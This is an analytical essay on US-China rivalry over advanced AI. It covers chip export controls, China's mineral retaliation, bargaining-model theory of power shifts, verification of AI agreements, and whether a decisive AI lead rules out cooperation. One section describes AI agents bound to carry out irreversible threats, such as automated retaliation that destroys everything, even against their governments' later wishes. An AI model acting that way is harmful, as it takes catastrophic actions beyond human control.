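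Chinese companies have also put more effort into their own AI chips since 2022. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C is still behind Nvidia's products but increasingly good enough for practical use, and that yields at the factories making such chips are improving. The controls probably encouraged this by guaranteeing demand, though the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry anyway. The controls also restrict the equipment that Chinese factories need, so they could raise or lower Chinese chip output overall. The reaction to the November rule suggests that foreign chips still matter a great deal. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

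China retaliated in December 2024, after the Biden administration widened the chip controls. It banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials, and tightened its checks on graphite exports. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In 2025 China added controls on rare earths, which electronics and weapons manufacturers need. The rare earth controls were mainly a response to American tariffs, so chip controls don't account for the whole dispute. China's export restrictions helped persuade Washington to back down in the trade war.

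### Could Washington trade the controls away?

China has made the minerals ban a bargaining chip. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce, and has since extended the suspension to January 27, 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out that China has suspended these restrictions without eliminating its system of export controls (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

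Washington could in principle use chips in the same way, for example by offering more of them in return for Chinese limits on dangerous AI development. But China would be accepting those limits in exchange for a supply that a later administration, or the same one, could cut off. China could ask for the chips first, but American officials would then have to trust it to keep its side of the bargain, because they can't easily recover chips once they have arrived.

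Trading in small instalments makes this easier, because neither side loses much if the other stops. The short extensions of the truce work this way. Instalments are less useful if a single delivery could give China a lasting advantage, or if a few months without chips could leave it permanently behind.

Recent events have given China little reason to rely on American promises. BIS issued the November rule days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders. The American government was divided. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, and the Treasury secretary had complained about delays at the Commerce Department. A week later, Trump helped restore Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, as head of Nvidia. Trump has also suggested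 that Washington might permit sales of Blackwell chips within a few years, after newer chips have overtaken them, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

A threat to keep the controls until China makes concessions has a similar weakness. American companies will keep pressing for sales, and each improvement in Chinese chips makes access to American ones less valuable. This gives Washington a reason to trade the controls away early and Beijing a reason to wait. The controls on rented computing may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

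Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that permission to buy chips may be worth little if it can be revoked. Chinese companies needed more compute, and Washington was willing to let them buy the chips, but Beijing kept most of them out. It reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in hardware that had passed through the United States. It also wanted to protect its own chip industry. And the more Chinese companies relied on American chips, the more damage Washington could do by cutting off the supply later.

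## Is the obstacle missing information or promises that cannot bind?

China worried that H200 chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities and that Washington might later cut off sales. A thorough enough inspection could show whether anyone had tampered with a chip, but not whether an American president would still allow sales in three years.

The contrast suggests a test for telling information problems from commitment problems. If a deal would hold once each side could see everything about the other, including its capabilities, plans and current actions, the obstacle is information; otherwise, it is commitment. Even then, neither side could see the future, because a government can't disclose what its successor will want.

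### Applying the test

Hidden capabilities create an information problem. Suppose an American laboratory has built a model far better than anything it has released, and Washington therefore demands better terms in a dispute with China. Chinese leaders may think Washington is bluffing. If they could examine the model, the two governments would agree about their prospects and could settle. But if they learned from it that a large shift in power was coming, the two governments would face a commitment problem instead.

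A secret breach of an agreed limit is also mostly an information problem. Two governments might promise not to train models above a certain size, while each suspects the other of doing so in a hidden data centre. If both could detect every breach immediately, each could usually respond before the other gained an advantage, so neither would benefit from cheating. The only exception is a breach that succeeds faster than anyone can react.

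When everyone acknowledges that a state leads in advanced AI, how it will use that lead later is a commitment problem, because its promises now may not bind it then. In the basic example from the bargaining model, both states have full information, yet no credible offer prevents war. Inspections wouldn't help in that example because they would only confirm what both states already know. A leading state with modest aims may also have trouble proving that they are modest. Costly signals might ease this information problem, but the state's aims could still change, or a new government could take power.

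### What outsiders can see

Much of what matters in AI is private. Algorithms, training data and a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) take up little physical space. Outsiders can test a public product, but the test won't reveal unreleased models, systems a government uses for cyberattacks, or plans for either.

Infrastructure is easier to see. Developing or running the most advanced AI on a large scale takes thousands of specialised chips for months, as well as buildings and a lot of electricity. Satellites can spot many data centres, and suppliers' records can reveal others. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* uses the arms control term "national technical means" for methods that need little or no access from the suspected state. It separates these from methods that need the state's permission or depend on rules about hardware. A government might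 still hide a data centre underground or underwater, and satellites can't show what the visible ones are running.

### How verification would work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that each state declare its large data centres and what it used them for. Verifiers would then check whether the chips in them did the declared work, whether that work complied with the rules, whether the same chips also did undeclared work, and whether the state had hidden data centres. A cheating state will look for the weakest check, so if three checks would each catch 95 percent of violations and the fourth only 30 percent, the whole system would catch little more than 30 percent.

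To find hidden data centres, verifiers could use inspections, cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers to track random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Inspectors could also compare buildings with their plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites.

Checking the work itself is harder. Verifiers could rerun randomly chosen pieces of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust and check that the results roughly match. Power meters could show whether the chips used more electricity than the declared work needed. Network taps, which record a sample of the data passing between chips, could show whether the traffic fitted the declaration. Or the chips could sign a record of the code and data they used, if their owner couldn't disable this feature.

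The remaining methods rely on people. Verifiers could interview staff and give whistleblowers a safe way to report violations, and national intelligence agencies could spy independently. Large AI projects have many possible witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a government could confine a violation to a small, loyal group, and AI may reduce the number of people needed. The rapid, automated research that rivals fear most would therefore weaken the methods closest to being ready.

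### What is ready

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Long use in other fields; little new technology needed | Confidence that they would expose a small, loyal team |
| Following chips | Inspections and cameras | Records for chips already sold |
| Rerunning work and metering power | Early methods for checking training runs | Tests that detect faked results; trusted computers and sensors |
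| Network taps | Some versions could fit existing equipment | Redesigned hardware for full coverage; reliable analysis of the traffic |
| Security features in chips | Early commercial versions | Designs that a hostile state can't defeat |

Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that a state could probably get around the technical methods until research and infrastructure improved substantially. Chip security has a poor record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant technologies. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The UK's AI Security Institute has used some of these security features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the software organisation OpenMined. The tests are encouraging, but Anthropic was cooperating, and an arms control system has to work against a state that wants to cheat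 and controls its own suppliers.

The researchers found a plausible answer to every way they identified of evading their main methods, and they consulted 18 experts. That is a good reason to build prototypes and attack them, but it can't show how the methods would fare against a capable intelligence service. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) also suggest in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement's political chances may depend on verification. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about the technical and political obstacles.

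### When inspection is itself a threat

A state that wants to prove its good behaviour could, in principle, let inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, therefore argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why states fail to limit their weapons. Their explanation is that inspectors may learn too much, since access that reveals a forbidden weapon can also reveal how to attack the country or outbuild it.

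In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. A deal has to meet what they call a transparency requirement, meaning that the monitor must be likely enough to catch cheating. Let S be the surplus that a deal creates, G the gain from completing the weapon compared with being caught, and k the cost of one period's attempt. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it doesn't, the monitor detects it with probability τ. With d as the discount factor, the state won't cheat if

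d × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ d × λ × G − k.

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. With d = 0.9, S = 2, G = 6, k = 0.1 and a 10 percent chance that each attempt succeeds, the monitor has to detect about 16 percent of unfinished attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent and nothing else changes, the monitor has to detect about 43 percent.

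Monitoring must also not make an attack so attractive that the monitor abandons the deal. Leaving timing aside, a deal can survive only if what the monitor could get by attacking with what it has learned, plus what the other state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, doesn't exceed the total value available. If the total is 10 and expelling the inspectors is worth 3.5, a deal can survive inspections that raise the monitor's value from attacking from 5 to 6, but not inspections that raise it to 7.

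Here the commitment problem causes the information problem. The monitor can't bind itself not to exploit what it sees, so the other state keeps the inspectors out, and then nobody can tell whether that state is cheating.

Without this danger, a deal is always possible in the model, even if one state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly, but the terms would have to reflect the first state's advantage. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a single period's effort is unlikely to succeed, which might not be true of an AI breakthrough.

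Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet before the 2003 war it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office responsible for Saddam Hussein's security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to bring down his government. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would also discover how low its military stocks were. These cases are good evidence that fear of what inspectors might learn can block arms control. They can't show how often that fear is the decisive obstacle, since other arms talks may have failed mainly for domestic reasons.

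The trade-off could be worse for AI than for missiles, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model without having to build it. Someone who learns the layout of a data centre also learns how to sabotage it.

### The "dead zone" and the cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. Their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues builds on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), which examines how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation. A technology is in the dead zone if its military and civilian versions look alike and it is used across much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look closely to detect cheating, and they see other secrets wherever they look.

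Vaynman and Volpe think this rules out an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector studying a general-purpose model might learn about its owner's weapons, intelligence work and leading companies. Krawec (2026) compares the tools one by one in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and is more hopeful that nuclear safeguards can guide the design of AI verification. A particular tool may well work for AI even if an agency modelled on the IAEA would not.

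Vaynman and Volpe want governments to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI instead of limiting AI itself. They compare this with long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in similar ways in the early 1960s. By the 1970s, armed forces had put missiles in remote underground silos while civilian agencies still launched rockets from above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Governments could likewise require military AI to carry digital watermarks, run on distinctive hardware or stay on isolated networks.

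A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards, audit members and deny military AI technology to outsiders that refused to comply. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from valuable markets. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

The cartel might make ordinary weapons easier to count, but it is a weak remedy for a race to a decisive advantage. A watermark identifies a system only if its owner wants it identified, so a cheating state could use an unmarked civilian model to plan an attack. Auditors could discover this only by inspecting civilian systems, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

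Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that the arrangement works only if no state can keep a secret advantage for long, if the first to reach artificial general intelligence can't use it to eliminate its rivals, and if the rules don't expose important company secrets. These conditions exclude much of the danger that makes a binding agreement hard to reach.

### Can a check protect the secrets it examines?

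Other researchers think better technology can reduce the trade-off. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a system that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

Baker and colleagues describe how such an inspection might work. The inspected state would send its models and records to a sealed computing cluster. The verifier would supply and operate the machines inside, while the inspected state controlled everything that left the building. The verifier might learn only "pass" or "fail". If a fixed test was too easy to fool, an AI auditor could investigate further, and the two sides could erase its memory afterwards.

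The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. Coe and Vaynman recount that the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own soil. American negotiators later proposed a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also decided that its armed forces were exaggerating the danger of inspections.

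This seems a good answer to the claim that verification must always reveal a model's contents. But Vaynman and Volpe may be right about the tools that governments have today. A hidden flaw in the sealed machines could expose everything at once, and both governments would need to trust hardware that one of them could have compromised. The method also doesn't hide the location of data centres, or what an interviewer learns from staff. Governments may tolerate revealing locations, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

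### From present conduct to future restraint

Even perfect verification would show only what a state has done and is doing. It can support a limit on training, because each side stays in the agreement as long as it sees the other complying and could still respond to a breach. But it can't support a promise to use a decisive lead generously, because the leader could follow every rule until its rival was helpless and then openly expel the inspectors.

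Verification is therefore most useful if an agreement stops the dangerous shift from happening. If the agreement only regulates what the leader does after the shift, inspectors can see the leader break its promises but cannot prevent this. Verification also becomes less effective over time. Better chips and algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer chips, so Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could prevent violations at a fixed capability level indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before those systems spread.

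One proposal goes beyond observation by having manufacturers build AI chips that slow down unless the verifier regularly renews a digital licence. If American chips needed a licence that China could refuse, Washington couldn't expel the inspectors and carry on as before. This would bind future conduct, provided nobody could remove the lock or build enough chips without one. Tamper-proofing good enough to protect the lock doesn't yet exist. China could also withhold a licence to extract concessions in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve enforcement, which would reduce this danger but slow enforcement.

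### AI agents that keep promises and threats

An AI agent, a system that acts on someone's behalf with little supervision, might also serve as a commitment device. In the basic example, the declining state would accept peace if it could count on about a third of the stake in every later period. The rising state could have an agent make those transfers and let the declining state confirm which model was running and what instructions it had. If nobody could then alter the agent, the promise would no longer depend on a future government's goodwill.

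The difficulty is making sure that nobody can alter the agent. A government that can retrain an agent, cut off its power or take back the assets it controls has bound itself to very little. Baker and colleagues see the same weakness in a proposal to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them, since people could remove the training. They point out that the people who removed it could become whistleblowers. That makes the commitment harder to break, but it could still be broken.

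A device that makes promises believable can do the same for threats. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues mentions automated retaliation as the extreme way to make a threat credible, and cites Herman Kahn's "doomsday machine". In the basic example, each state can get 4 by fighting before power shifts, so neither has to accept less. Suppose one state gives its weapons to an agent that will destroy everything of value to both unless the rival accepts 1. A rival that believes this will give in, because 1 is better than nothing. It would have less reason to believe the same threat from a human leader, who would give up the 4 available from an ordinary war by carrying it out.

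Each state would then have a reason to bind itself first. If both did so at about the same time with incompatible demands, their agents could carry out threats that neither government would have chosen to carry out itself. A state could protect itself with an agent that always refused extortion, but only if its rival learned of the agent before making its threat irrevocable.

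## What changes when the power shift is a choice?

In the basic example, power shifts regardless of what either government does. A lead in AI would instead come from decisions to build data centres, train models and put them to military use. Political scientists call this an endogenous power shift, one that a state brings about by its own investment.

When the power shift is a choice, the two states have new ways to avoid war. A state that expects an attack if it invests may decide not to invest. The two states can also bargain over the investment itself, before either has the new power.

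### Bargaining over the sources of power

A rising state could make its promise of generous terms believable by giving up some of the strength that would let it break that promise. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, models two states that negotiate over a territory and a stock of military resources. Each state's share of the resources determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. The states never fight in this two-period model, however large or fast the power shift would otherwise have been.

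In the worked example, the rising state can keep some of its gain. If it gave up enough of that gain that its rival's chance of winning fell only to 0.44, war next period would be worth 3.4 to the rival. The rival could then accept peace today, which would be worth up to 4.06 to it, compared with 4 from fighting. In every later period, the rising state would concede about a third of the stake, because its rival could get that much by force. The rising state would still get almost 6 out of 10 overall, compared with 4 from a war now.

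Chadefaux gives historical examples of such restraint, including Choiseul, an 18th-century French foreign minister who kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Chadefaux also argues that restraint is more common than it looks, because states often hold back without any negotiation. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because when no war happens, it is hard to tell whether restraint prevented one or nobody was going to start one.

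### What brings war back

The peaceful result holds only if both states know everything relevant, can transfer power in any quantity, and give up resources that have no value except in war.

The last condition often fails, because many sources of power are also worth having for their own sake. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) examines one of them, territory. In the paper's simplest model, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, and in each round one state makes a demand that the other can accept or fight over. The demanding state gains c(1 − d)² of the land per round, where c is the other side's cost of war and d is the discount factor. With the usual d = 0.9 and c = 1, that is 1 percent of all the land. If the demanding state started with half, it would have everything after fifty rounds, without a war.

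If a small gain in territory greatly improves a state's chance of winning, the state that starts out ahead ends up with nearly everything, but if the effect is weak, the two settle into a rough balance. Even without a sudden jump in the odds, war can result if the states can't divide the land finely enough. Very patient states may then fight over even the smallest possible concession, because they care so much about its long-run effects.

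Fearon assumed that both states were equally patient. Chadefaux shows that war can return if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. The declining state then wants large concessions now to protect its later position, but the rising state doesn't value later gains enough to make those concessions. He suggests that the most dangerous pair may be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, which would describe China and the United States if American AI pulled ahead. But he warns that nobody can observe a state's patience directly, so the suggestion is speculative.

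Some kinds of power, such as a first nuclear weapon, also can't be gained or given up in small steps. A state may therefore be unable to give up enough to reassure its rival without becoming the side that needs protection.

Knowledge is hard to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this is less serious than it seems, because knowledge mostly makes material resources more effective. In his illustrative formula, power equals Mᵃ × I¹⁻ᵃ, where M is material resources and I is things like knowledge and morale. If a is one half, a state whose knowledge quadrupled could return to its old power by giving up three-quarters of its material resources.

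A concession can also be too damaging for reasons unrelated to the state receiving it. Giving up weapons to calm one neighbour weakens a state against all its other neighbours. Domestic opponents may treat the concession as treason. Some did in Japan when prime minister Hamaguchi signed a naval limitation agreement in 1930, and an assassin tried to kill him. A new leader might also rebuild what the old one gave up.

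Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, raise a more basic objection. If a state hands over territory before it acquires a new weapon, the balance changes only temporarily. Its rival still expects to lose ground when the weapon arrives, so the rival will demand further concessions. If the weapon matters enough, these might have to be large enough to threaten the survival of the state making them. Chadefaux's states avoid this problem because they bargain over everything that determines the next period's odds, which would include the weapon. Bas and Coe assume instead that neither state can monitor the other well enough to enforce a ban. The two studies therefore disagree mainly about whether states can bargain over the weapon itself or must compensate for it with something else.

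### Investing in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment. In their model, a target state first decides whether to arm. Its rival then receives an imperfect signal about that decision and chooses between making an offer and starting a preventive war. If there is no war, any investment makes the target stronger in the next period.

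The outcome depends on three quantities. G is the increase in what the target could get by fighting if it had the weapons, discounted because the gain comes later. The programme costs k, and a preventive war would destroy L. If G is no larger than k, the target has no reason to arm. If G is larger than k but no larger than L, the target arms and its rival tolerates it, because a preventive war would destroy at least as much as the rival would lose by living with the weapons.

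The interesting case is when G is larger than both. If the rival sees every programme, the target knows that arming will bring an attack, so it doesn't arm and there is no war. This is the opposite of what happens in the basic example, where full information was no help. If the rival detects a programme only with probability s, the target will still stay out if

(1 − s) × G ≤ k.

In a simplified example with a total stake of 1 and no discounting, fighting is worth 0.2 to the unarmed target and 0.6 to its rival, and war destroys the remaining 0.2. Weapons would cost the target 0.1 and raise its value from fighting to 0.6, a gain of 0.4. To deter the target, the rival then has to detect at least 75 percent of weapons programmes.

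When the chance of detection is only 50 percent, neither side can settle on a predictable strategy. If the rival never attacked without evidence of arming, the target would have reason to arm. If it always attacked, the target would have no reason to arm, and the rival would then have no reason to attack. In equilibrium, the target arms two times in three, and the rival attacks half the time when it sees no evidence. As a result, the rival attacks a target that hasn't armed one time in six.

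This mistake is more common when war is easier, as Debs and Monteiro also find. If war were worth 0.7 to the rival, and so destroyed only 0.1, the target would arm 40 percent of the time. The rival would still attack half the time when it had no evidence, so it would attack an unarmed target in 30 percent of all cases.

Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. American leaders expected an easy victory, feared what Iraq could do with nuclear weapons, and couldn't rule out a hidden programme. In their account, inconclusive evidence was therefore enough to make war attractive. This fits the fact that Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear programme. The account is less convincing about the timing, because United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and were finding no sign of such a programme. The evidence was improving, and Washington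 could have waited for more before deciding to invade.

### Judging how close a rival is

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival does not know whether a programme exists. In many cases, everyone knows that one exists but not how soon it will succeed.

In June 1946, President Truman wrote himself a note that included the idea of building plenty of atomic bombs and dropping "one on Stalin". But he did nothing to prevent the Soviet Union from getting its own bomb, which it tested three years later. Bas and Coe attribute his inaction partly to an American belief that the Soviets would need much longer. In their model, as in their later one, the timing of the shift depends partly on chance, so a rival has to act on the shift it expects, which may differ from the one that occurs.

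They also find that war can break out before either state has the weapon, and that this is more likely if one state is expected to get it first and both expect a war once that happens. The other state then fears a later war as well as a worse peace, while Fearon's declining state feared only a worse peace. An AI race in which the lead might change hands would be closer to this case than to a single shift in one direction.

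In Debs and Monteiro's model, better intelligence should deter states from arming. In Bas and Coe's later model it can encourage them, perhaps because an observer who trusts its intelligence can wait longer before attacking, which gives the other state more time to advance its programme or win concessions. Whether monitoring deters a state therefore depends on whether the observer would act when it first saw an investment or wait until the programme was nearly complete. Sabotage and missile defence can also backfire, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, and a measure that discourages one state may encourage another.

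### Paying a state not to build

Concessions, as well as threats of war, can stop a weapons programme. William Spaniel's *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019) analyses deals in which a rival gives a state most of what the state would gain from nuclear weapons, so that building them is no longer worth the expense.

The earlier numbers illustrate this if we change one of them, so that war is worth only 0.3 to the rival. War would then destroy 0.5, more than the 0.4 that the weapons would shift, so the rival's threat to attack is not credible. If left alone, the target would build the weapons, get 0.6 and spend 0.1, for a net 0.5. If the rival offers it 0.5 not to build them, the target does equally well and the rival keeps 0.5, rather than the 0.4 it would have if the target armed. A slightly larger offer leaves both better off, because the target doesn't spend money on the programme.

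The rival keeps paying because the target could still build the weapons if the payments stopped. The target has no reason to take the money and build anyway, because the weapons cost 0.1 and would bring in at most 0.1 more. But if the target gave up the ability to build for good, or expected to lose it, it would have to trust its rival to keep paying without getting anything in return.

### What happened to nuclear programmes

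In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Iraq responded by expanding a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the attack removed one investment but made the next one harder to detect.

Osirak was also open to international inspection. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes and notes that many of these programmes were "peaceful" and under IAEA safeguards. This counts against the claim that visible investment keeps the peace. Inspectors can confirm that a reactor exists and account for its fuel, but they can't determine what the government will want to do with it in ten years.

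Libya comes closest to a simple case of a state giving up a weapons programme in exchange for concessions. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to dismantle his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and sanctions were soon lifted. In 2011, NATO aircraft intervened in support of an uprising against him, and rebels killed him. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons. Libya was still far from having a bomb in 2003, so keeping the nuclear programme might not have saved him. But by giving it up completely, he lost whatever leverage it gave him over how other states later treated him.

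Iran kept much more of its nuclear program under the 2015 agreement, which limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent and its stockpile to 300 kilograms in return for relief from sanctions. These limits lengthened the time Iran would have needed to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was complying, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 under a new president and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

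This fits Spaniel's account quite well. When the payments stopped, Iran went back to the programme it had limited. But Iran's ability to restart the programme, which gave it leverage, also alarmed Israel, which was not a party to the deal. Israel attacked in June 2025 and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later, although American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of its most enriched uranium. The United Nations restored its sanctions in September.

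Libya gave up its nuclear programme and had little left to bargain with, while Iran kept enough of its programme that it was attacked. There may have been a safe middle position, but it would have had to satisfy several other governments at once and remain acceptable after their elections. These few cases can't establish how often deals fail, since they are famous partly because they went wrong. South Africa voluntarily dismantled its bombs around 1990 and was not attacked.

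### From bombs to AI

The models fit nuclear weapons because a bomb is expensive and has almost no civilian use. A deal not to build one saves money that both sides can share. AI investment is different because companies fund most of it and expect to profit.

The result in the earlier example changes considerably if the investment has a civilian value of 0.3 as well as its military effect. That civilian value is lost if the rival attacks.

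| | Weapon with no civilian use | AI with a civilian value of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection needed to deter investment | 75% | about 86% |
| Payment the investor would accept to forgo it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| What the rival would keep after paying | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| What the rival would keep if the investment went ahead | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Can the rival buy it out? | Yes | No |

The purchase now fails because forgoing the investment destroys wealth. The AI is worth 0.3 and costs 0.1, so stopping it leaves the two sides with 0.2 less to share. The purchase could work again if both governments thought the AI might cause a disaster, since this would lower its value to them. Otherwise, the two sides would lose less by allowing civilian use and limiting only the military gain, which is hard when the same model can serve both purposes.

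Chadefaux's formula suggests one way to do this. Compute is a material resource that governments can count, and algorithms resemble the knowledge that multiplies it, so a state could in principle offset better algorithms by running fewer chips. But a country that had to give up three-quarters of its chips after a breakthrough would also lose much of the economic benefit. Chadefaux says of power in general that China might not slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and the same is probably true of the United States and its AI companies.

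Private investment also makes deterrence less reliable. In the models, a single government weighs the risk of an attack against the gains from investing. An AI company mostly weighs its own profits and the risk of falling behind competitors, so a foreign threat deters it only if its government responds by regulating it. A rival state might therefore attack over an investment that no official chose.

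AI also lacks a clear threshold, as critics of MAIM point out, so a rival can't easily wait until success seems imminent before attacking. Rivals can see much of the spending on data centres, so they would rarely doubt that a programme existed, but they would be unsure of its purpose and progress, as with Iran. Debs and Monteiro's result about perfectly visible investment therefore applies only in a weak form: a government will hold back if its rival can recognise the dangerous part of the investment in time and would attack over it.

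Fearon's result about gradual change applies better to AI, at least regarding the danger of war. A state that lost power to a rival's AI in small steps could still end up with almost nothing, especially if AI speeds up AI research and so makes a small lead grow, much as a little extra land does in the harsher version of his model. But Fearon's stronger state chooses the size of each demand and can keep it small enough for its rival to accept, whereas a government racing to build advanced AI may not know how capable its next model will be until it has trained it.

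## Does the prospect of decisive advantage rule out agreement?

Because a lead in AI comes from investment, two states could in principle agree to hold back before either has gained much. Pessimists answer that no such agreement can survive if a state could win permanent power over its rival by breaking it. Their argument has five premises:

1. A decisive lead in AI is possible.
2. At least one state expects a good chance of getting it.
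3. The lead is worth more than any penalty other states could impose.
4. Other states could not catch cheating in time to stop it.
5. No promise about how to use the lead would bind the winner.

If all five are true, someone will cheat on an agreement not to race, and the winner will break an agreement to share the winnings.

### Why the argument needs every premise

If a decisive lead were impossible, each state could still punish the other afterwards, and ordinary bargaining would continue. If neither state expected to gain such a lead, neither would give up the benefits of cooperation to try for it. Large enough penalties would deter a state from trying, and early enough detection would let the other state stop it. If the winner could be held to a promise, the states could race and still guarantee the loser an acceptable share.

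A very large prize can make up for poor odds, though. In the earlier example, where cooperation was worth 10 and a decisive lead 50, a state needed a better than 20 percent chance of success for cheating to be worthwhile. If the lead were worth 500, a chance above 2 percent would be enough. So the pessimist only has to show that other states would sometimes fail to stop cheating, even if it is hard to hide.

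Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept much of this argument. They think a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely, and that an American promise to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. They also point out that most leading AI companies plan to automate AI research, which is the most likely route to such a lead.

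Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, lend some support to the premise about penalties. They argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or its rivals sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little extra reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a programme against sabotage is expensive, and that a state that pressed on regardless would reveal hostile aims, which would help its rivals justify harsher measures.

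But they reject the premise that nobody could catch cheating in time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but they answer that most projections are for months or years. They therefore think the threat of sabotage could lead to agreements that states verify and enforce.

People who want the United States to race come closer to the full argument. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes advocates who consider a race inevitable and think cooperation with China may be naive. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

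The premise about promises may also be too strong. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could deliberately build trust. If rivals expected to catch up eventually, American promises would only have to last until then. But a large fine for breaking a promise would look small after enormous economic growth, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

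### Insurance before the winner is known

A state that doesn't know whether it will win has a reason to avoid the race. Suppose the winner would take all of a stake worth 10, each side has an even chance of winning, and each gives up 1 to race. Each side can then expect 4 on average from racing, but would get 5 from an agreement to hold back and share the stake equally.

Leaders who fear ruin more than they want dominance will prefer the agreement by a wider margin. If having everything is worth 10 to them and having nothing is worth 0, an agreement that gives them half might be worth 8. Even if racing had no downside except the chance of losing, they would race only if their chance of winning were above 80 percent.

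In an agreement, each side would give up its chance of a decisive advantage to avoid the risk that the other gains one. The agreement has to prevent either side from gaining that advantage, because the winner would have no reason to compensate the loser afterward.

The opportunity for agreement may disappear once the likely winner is clear. Suppose two states are competing for a prize worth 10, and racing costs each of them 1. If one state's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, it can expect to gain 8 from racing, so it will refuse an even split. Its rival could offer it 8 of the 10, but that might leave the leader strong enough to take the rest later. The rival can now expect to gain nothing from racing, so it may consider an attack instead.

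Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If each state thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 6 from racing, and no division of 10 can give both that much. This is an information problem, but the information that would correct it might also reveal which state will win.

Katzke and Futerman describe a similar dilemma. China might tolerate an American project if China still had a good enough chance of winning the race, but in a race that close, neither country could spare time for safety. A comfortable American lead would leave time for safety but give China more reason to attack. In a war game they cite, states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, though players in a game risk much less than governments do.

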